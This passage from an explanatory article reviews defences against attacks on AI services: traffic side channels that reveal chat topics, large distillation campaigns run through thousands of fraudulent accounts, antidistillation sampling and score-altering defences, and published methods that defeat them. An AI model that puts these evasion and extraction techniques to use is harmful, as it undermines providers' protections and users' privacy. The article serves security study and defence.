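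McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that an observer could find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. They warn that these figures are projections, and their data are too limited to establish that there would be no false alarms. Even a classifier that raised none on 11,700 unrelated conversations could have an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 3,900. At that rate, an observer who caught a fifth of the target conversations would be right only about 7% of the time.

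They then tested three ways of disguising the traffic. Random padding adds a random number of characters to each piece of the answer. Batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection mixes fake packets with the real ones. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which was among the hardest models to protect.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
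| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | text arrives in bursts |
| Packet injection | 98.1% | 93.3% | two to three times as much traffic |

Padding hides the length of each token but not the timing, and the total amount of data in a long answer still reveals some information. Batching and injection worked better on some other models. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. Injection cut the classifier's score for Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% when it used only packet sizes.

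OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced protections between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. Other providers declined or didn't reply. Microsoft, which employs both researchers, says that padding reduced the risk on its own service to a level it no longer considers a practical threat.

That is plausible for a single conversation, although a remaining score of 93% makes it sound too optimistic. In the main test, the same model on Microsoft's service scored 93.4% without protection. The researchers projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were a target, an observer trying to find a tenth of the targets would be right about only 2.3% of the conversations they flagged.

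The judgement is less safe when an observer watches the same person for weeks. Padding adds fresh noise to each conversation, so each one gives the observer another sample. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of target conversations and 0.1% of others, and one user in 10,000 always asks about the target topic. After a single flag, the chance that the observer has found that user is only about 2%. If the classifier also flags the same person's next conversation, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to 80%.

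McDonald and Bar Or didn't test this kind of accumulation, but they expect it to help an attacker. They did collect more conversations to train the classifiers, about 121,000 in all for GPT-4o, and every type of classifier improved with more training data. An observer can gather such data in advance by holding their own conversations with the same model.

### Whether operators can limit queries

Many noise defences depend on the operator being able to limit how often an attacker queries the model. Attempts to copy commercial language models are the clearest evidence that this can fail. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used the answers to train their own models, a form of model extraction known as distillation.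 Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

This averages about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't stand out from an ordinary busy customer's use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that operate large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

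The attribution is based on Anthropic's own evidence, such as payment details and technical data about the requests. The company also uses the episode to argue for export controls on advanced chips, but it has little reason to exaggerate how easily people got around its own restrictions.

These campaigns show how many queries a well-funded attacker can send. The 43,000 queries of the TableBuilder attack would come to fewer than two per account if they were spread over 24,000 accounts. The campaigns did not involve noise, so they don't show how well it would have worked.

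Large campaigns risk discovery. Anthropic noticed coordinated accounts sending the same kinds of prompts tens of thousands of times, and it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. An attack on Diffix that needs 32 queries would not produce such a pattern. A statistics office that approves each user by hand can also enforce a query limit much better than a chat service that anyone can join with an email address.

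Nobody knows how often attackers average away noise in practice. Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected, and someone who extracted records from a database would have no reason to announce it. The published attacks don't give a success rate either. Aircloak reported that two teams succeeded in its first bounty programme, but researchers who try and fail seldom publish. The Diffix and TableBuilder cases show only that each design failed against people who knew how it worked, with a number of queries that a real attacker could send.

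### Restricting the interface

Providers can also return less information or remove settings that help attackers. Carlini and colleagues' attack to find the width of commercial models needed both the logprobs that the interface returned and the option to add a bias to any token's logit. The interface returned logprobs for only a few of the most likely tokens, but an attacker could raise an unlikely token's logit until it appeared in the list, then work out its original value. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack, which made it harder without adding noise.

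Security was clearly the reason in that case, and OpenAI also gives it as the reason for padding streamed answers with random characters. Its documentation describes the padding as a defence against "certain side-channel attacks". OpenAI adds it by default, but customers who trust their network can turn it off to save data.

Some of OpenAI's reasoning models no longer return logprobs, and Anthropic's own interface rejects requests to Claude Opus 4.7 that set a temperature other than the default. Both changes hinder attackers, but a provider could also make them to simplify its service or to prevent poor answers from unusual settings.

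Withholding logprobs does more for security than fixing the temperature, because it forces an attacker to make many more queries. An attacker facing a fixed temperature can't choose a more convenient one, but can still average the answers to repeated queries.

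## What randomness costs in answer quality

An honest customer usually asks a question once and gets an answer with the full noise. If the noise on a score has standard deviation σ, the customer's error is typically about σ, while an attacker who averages n answers about the same fact typically has an error of about σ/√n. In the earlier example of telling a score of 0.90 from one of 0.88, the customer's score is typically off by 0.1, and the attacker's average of 540 answers by about 0.004.

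Extra noise raises the number of queries an attacker needs faster than it raises the error in a customer's answers. By the square law, a provider that wants to make an attack take 100 times as many queries has to make every answer ten times as noisy. That might be worthwhile if customers could tolerate the noise, but quality often holds steady up to some level of noise and then collapses.

### The same noise for a customer and an attacker

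Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured both the protection noise gives and its effect on accuracy, using an image classifier that sorts photographs into 100 classes. They added fresh Gaussian noise to its logits until its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 47.2%, about three-quarters of the original. The attacker then sent 25,000 photographs, averaged one or more noisy answers for each, and trained a surrogate on the results.

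| Noisy answers averaged per photograph | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

A surrogate trained on clean answers reached 60.5% accuracy, so averaging 16 answers removed nearly all the protection. Even with one noisy answer per photograph, the surrogate was slightly more accurate than the noisy service, because training averages out part of the noise across photographs. A customer who asks once still gets the right label only 47% of the time.

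The noise does the most damage on difficult inputs, which are the ones a customer is more likely to need help with. It changed the label for 43% of all photographs, but for 73% of the 20% of photographs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores.

In a second test, noise lowered a language model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72.0% to 53.1%. Two of the three surrogates then gained nothing from copying it. But these two had scored 59.0% and 64.2% before copying it, so the noise had made the service less accurate than these models, which the attacker already owned.

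Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only to accounts that a detector has flagged, which spares most honest customers but makes the protection depend on the detector. The campaigns against Claude show how hard detection can be. The researchers also recommend fixed noise, which held the surrogate at 50.3% even with 16 repeats, but they acknowledge that an attacker could get around it by sending near-duplicate queries.

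### Customers can vote, but they pay for every vote

A customer can also ask several times and take the most common answer. For language models that reason before answering, researchers call this self-consistency. If a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is right 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%.

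Wang and colleagues also tested voting on a version of the classifier that returned only labels. One noisy label was right 47.3% of the time, and the majority of 64 labels was right 63.1%. A customer would therefore pay 64 times as much for almost the accuracy that the clean service gives with one answer.

An attacker who wants a single fact has to repeat only one question, whereas a customer who wants to average out the noise has to repeat every question. A business that classifies a million photographs a month would need 64 million queries, 64 for each photograph. Voting also works only when a program can tell whether two answers agree, so it can't choose among five drafts of a letter.

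### How small errors add up in long answers

A language model makes a random choice at every token, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each token has a small probability q of introducing an error that the rest of the answer never corrects, an answer of n tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance of a fatal token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
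| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 14% | practically none |

Raising the chance of a fatal error per token from 0.1% to 0.2% would not be noticeable in a one-line answer, but it cuts the share of intact 1,000-token answers from 37% to 14%. This estimate is pessimistic when a person or a later step can catch mistakes. Models that reason at length often correct their own errors, so those errors aren't fatal in this sense.

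Raising the temperature can increase q very quickly because the vocabulary contains so many unsuitable tokens. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99.9% and 50,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. The table shows how often the model would pick a senseless token at other temperatures.

| Temperature | Chance of a senseless token |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00005% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
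| 1.2 | 1.9% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 88% |

Each senseless token remains very unlikely at temperature 1.5, but there are 50,000 of them, and their probabilities add up. In a real model the probabilities are less even and the collapse comes at a different temperature, but the cause is the same. The earlier tests on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B showed that adding noise to the logits does similar damage. Private prediction also makes answers worse.

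### What experiments with temperature found

For several years, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) was the usual reference. Renze and Guven gave nine models multiple-choice questions at temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between 0 and 1. This is limited evidence that randomness leaves answer quality intact, because the models are now old and a provider trying to hide a secret would need temperatures above 1.

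Newer models differ a great deal in how much accuracy they lose at higher temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, six lost 17 to 38 points between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the other seven lost at most 10. The lost points came from answers that ran on until they hit the length limit or never stated a choice. This pattern fits compounding errors better than a loss of factual knowledge.

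Some facts also withstand higher sampling temperatures than others. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures how firmly a model has stored a fact by finding the "breaking" temperature at which the model loses confidence in its answer.

Temperature affects some models' answer quality even below 1. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. Without extended reasoning, the other four got worse as the temperature rose, and one lost 12 points. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, improved as the temperature rose.

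*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results in mathematics were best at moderate temperatures. Out of 156 attempts at each setting, the model succeeded 49 times at temperature 0, 50 times at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 times at 1.0. The paper presents the last figure as the start of a decline, but a difference of four could easily be chance.

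*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) ran a much larger experiment, covering programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. It typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. The temperature ranges in which a model can solve different questions efficiently typically overlapped. A provider that raised the temperature beyond the shared range would therefore worsen answers to many kinds of question at once.

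The collapse is very steep in *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column uses the square law to estimate roughly how many more samples an attacker would need to detect a small shift in one token's probability.

| Temperature | Problems solved | Samples an attacker needs, compared with temperature 1 |
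|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 80.5% | about 3.2 times |
| 1.90 | 69.9% | about 3.6 times |
| 2.26 | 27.9% | about 5.1 times |

When the temperature rises from 1.78 to 2.26, the customer loses about two-thirds of the correct answers and the attacker needs about 60% more queries. These are small models, and the largest commercial ones might tolerate higher temperatures. Outsiders can't easily check, because some providers no longer let users set the temperature.

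### Creative writing and variety

People recommend a high temperature most often for creative writing, but human ratings give this advice only limited support. People rated the quality and diversity of text generated at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3 for the 2024 paper that introduced min-p, a way of discarding unlikely tokens, and for a follow-up study by the same researchers. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings. In the follow-up study, min-p beat its rivals only at high temperatures, where its ratings for both quality and diversity were lower than those it received in cooler conditions. Readers apparently give little credit for variety when the text is incoherent.

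Raising the temperature is also a weak way to make a model's answers as varied as people's. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4's free-text answers remained less diverse than those of human participants even when the temperature was raised.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Senseless tokens cause much of the damage, so software can discard them before the random draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

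In the example with one sensible token and 50,000 senseless ones, the sensible token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1.5. With min-p set to 0.1, the software discards every token below 7.3%, including all 50,000 senseless ones. This restores the quality of the answer but leaves only one token to choose from. Truncation therefore also removes noise that an attacker would otherwise have to average away. When there are several sensible tokens, min-p keeps them, and the higher temperature still makes their probabilities more equal.

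It is also uncertain how much truncation improves answers at ordinary settings. The paper that introduced min-p reported better quality and diversity than other methods, and a leading machine-learning conference selected it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer and colleagues went back to its data and disagreed on nearly every point:

- The paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. Its authors added them after Schaeffer and colleagues raised the issue.
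- In 12 comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p, min-p was significantly better in five. After a correction for the number of tests, one remained.
- When asked which method they preferred, more of the raters chose plain sampling than min-p.
- On GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 on nine families and sizes of model, each with and without instruction training. Min-p did no better than the other methods when every method got the same number of settings to try. With a different prompt format, it came out ahead on 2 of 12 models.

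The only comparison that remained significant after the correction was against plain sampling, for quality at temperature 3, where truncation should help most. La Rosa similarly found that truncation improved accuracy mainly for models that high temperatures had badly damaged, and that no truncation method beat plain sampling where accuracy was stable. The GSM8K comparison used each method's best score across all temperatures, which is relevant to a user who can choose the temperature. A provider that insisted on a high temperature for security would have more reason to use min-p, but doing so would remove much of the noise that the high temperature had added.

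### When randomness costs nothing or helps

Some randomness is useful because greedy output gives the same answer every time, so asking again can't correct a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of its random attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the programmer can find the successful one by running tests. Researchers call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) studies how to choose the temperature for generating and testing several attempts, and for majority voting in mathematics, with 256 samples per question at each temperature.

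Randomness can even improve a single long answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares greedy output with temperature 0.6 on Qwen3-32B, with the model's weights compressed to two bits each. Moving from greedy output to temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of answers that got stuck in a loop fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the average length fell from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. A random choice can break a repetition that greedy output would continue indefinitely. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, which the compression had ruined, temperature made no difference.

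A moderate temperature often doesn't make answers worse, but attackers already face that much randomness. The experiments that recovered hidden PINs and other secret numbers all used temperature 1. To get more protection, a provider has to raise the temperature into the range where many models start to fail.

### Changing a model's reasoning to spoil copies

A provider can also choose its changes deliberately, so that they hurt a surrogate more than a customer. Savani and colleagues designed antidistillation sampling to do this for language models that show their reasoning. An attacker can train a surrogate on that reasoning, so the method favours tokens that would make it less useful for training.

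The provider first takes a small model as a stand-in for the attacker's surrogate. It works out which change to the stand-in's weights would most quickly increase its errors on a set of problems, and makes a second copy with a tiny change in that direction. For each possible next token, it then computes

score = ln p(token) / T + λ × (ln p₂(token) − ln p₁(token)) / ε

Here p is the token's probability under the provider's own model at temperature 1, and p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities under the stand-in and the stand-in's slightly worsened copy. The size of the change to the weights is ε, and λ sets the strength of the defence. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the stand-in does, training a surrogate on that token would push the surrogate in the same bad direction. The softmax of these scores gives the probabilities for the next token.

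Antidistillation sampling works better than raising the temperature. To bring the surrogate below the accuracy it had before copying, Savani and colleagues had to raise the temperature until the original model solved only 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the original model could still solve 70%.

That is still a large loss, and the accuracy figure understates it. In one example at the 70% setting, the model is asked how much a painter earned. It first repeats the word "fiber" over and over and refuses to discuss painting charges, then starts its reasoning again and gets the right answer. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that such visible defects also help the attacker, who can filter out the spoiled reasoning or ask again.

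*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares antidistillation sampling with its own method, CALA, which builds a similar change into a small add-on during training. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems solved at four strengths of each defence.

| Strength | Original, antidistillation sampling | Surrogate | Original, CALA | Surrogate |
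|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 89.7% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 55.5% |
| Second | 84.0% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 50.8% |
| Third | 78.9% | 50.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Strongest | 64.8% | 38.6% | 65.1% | 34.2% |

CALA did better at every strength, and plain temperature sampling did worse than CALA. Beyond the weakest setting, however, both defences lowered the original model's score slightly more than the surrogate's. Strengthening antidistillation sampling from the weakest setting to the strongest lowered the original's score by 24.9 points and the surrogate's by 22.4.

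Antidistillation sampling also made answers slower, because the stand-in models have to run for every token. A batch took 89 seconds with antidistillation sampling, 32 with CALA and 26 with neither. Dao and colleagues also checked the reasoning when both methods had about the same accuracy. It was strictly valid in 31 of 50 answers with antidistillation sampling and 36 of 50 with CALA, a difference that could be due to chance.

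### More queries and more training

Averaging doesn't remove the bias that antidistillation sampling adds, because the bias is in the same direction every time. But the tokens are still random, so an attacker can ask again and keep the better answers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested this with 5,231 GSM8K problems. They first deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which needed no extra queries and recovered much of the surrogate's lost accuracy. They then asked each question that got a wrong answer up to two more times. At the three weakest of the five strengths they tested, this almost fully restored the surrogate's accuracy, using twice as many queries as problems.

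Libon and colleagues suggest a sensible way to decide how many queries to allow an attacker in such tests. If a defence makes more answers wrong, honest customers have to ask again more often, and an attacker should get at least as many attempts as those customers need. Libon and colleagues call this the matched-utility budget, and it grows as the defence gets stronger. At the higher strengths they tested, it was enough for an almost complete recovery.

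The attack assumes the attacker can recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for school mathematics and harder for an essay. Some interfaces also let the user write the start of the model's answer. Making every answer begin with "First" raised the surrogate's accuracy by about five more points.

Attackers can also repair the surrogate afterwards. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports training surrogates on reasoning spoiled at three levels of severity, which reduced the original model's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The surrogates were then trained further by rewarding correct answers. After that, those from the two milder settings did almost as well as one that had copied clean reasoning, and better than a model that had copied nothing. Only the 86% setting did lasting damage to the surrogate, and it also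 left the original model hardly worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

### Changing a classifier's scores without changing its labels

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, adapted antidistillation sampling to classifiers. A classifier returns all its scores instead of drawing one at random, so the defence shifts the scores in a chosen direction, and the same image always gets the same altered scores. In their view, if a defence lowers the classifier's accuracy by as many points as it lowers the surrogate's, the provider might as well release a worse classifier.

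The unmodified method fails this test. On CIFAR-100, a strength of 0.5 lowered the classifier's accuracy by 12.2 points and the surrogate's by only 5.9. The method alters the output by about the same amount for every image, so it changes the label when the classifier was unsure, but a surrogate learns little from those images anyway.

Softening the scores with a higher temperature didn't help. On its own, a temperature of 4 raised the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.7 points, because softer scores show more clearly which classes the classifier treats as similar. With antidistillation added, softening made the surrogate worse but narrowed the classifier's margins by the same factor. An antidistillation strength of 0.2, almost harmless without softening, lowered the classifier's accuracy by 25.1 points. Every temperature tested gave the same poor trade-off between weakening the surrogate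 and preserving the classifier's accuracy.

ADS-C fixes this by limiting the strength of the change for each image. Suppose the top class leads a rival by 3.0 in logits and the method closes that gap by 10 for each unit of strength. A strength of 0.5 would put the rival ahead. ADS-C limits the strength to (3.0 − 0.05)/10, or 0.295, which leaves the top class ahead by 0.05. It repeats the calculation for every rival whose gap is shrinking and uses the smallest result, capped at the requested strength. The top label never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

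| Data | Surrogate from clean scores | Surrogate from ADS-C scores | Surrogate from labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

On CIFAR-100, the surrogate lost 17.4 points while customers who read only the label lost nothing. But an attacker can also read only the label, and the last column shows that this attacker does about as well as one with clean scores. So on these data, ADS-C doesn't reduce what a well-informed attacker can get, and returning labels alone would protect the classifier equally well. ADS-C lets the provider keep returning scores, but those scores mislead customers who use them, for instance to decide which cases a person should review.

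To hinder copying from labels, the provider has to return some wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried lifting the limit for a random tenth of images. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6.4 points and the labels-only surrogate's from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the classifier lost 7.9 points, almost as much as the surrogate, which lost about 8.4. They choose the tenth only once, so, as with other fixed noise, repeating a query doesn't help attackers or customers.
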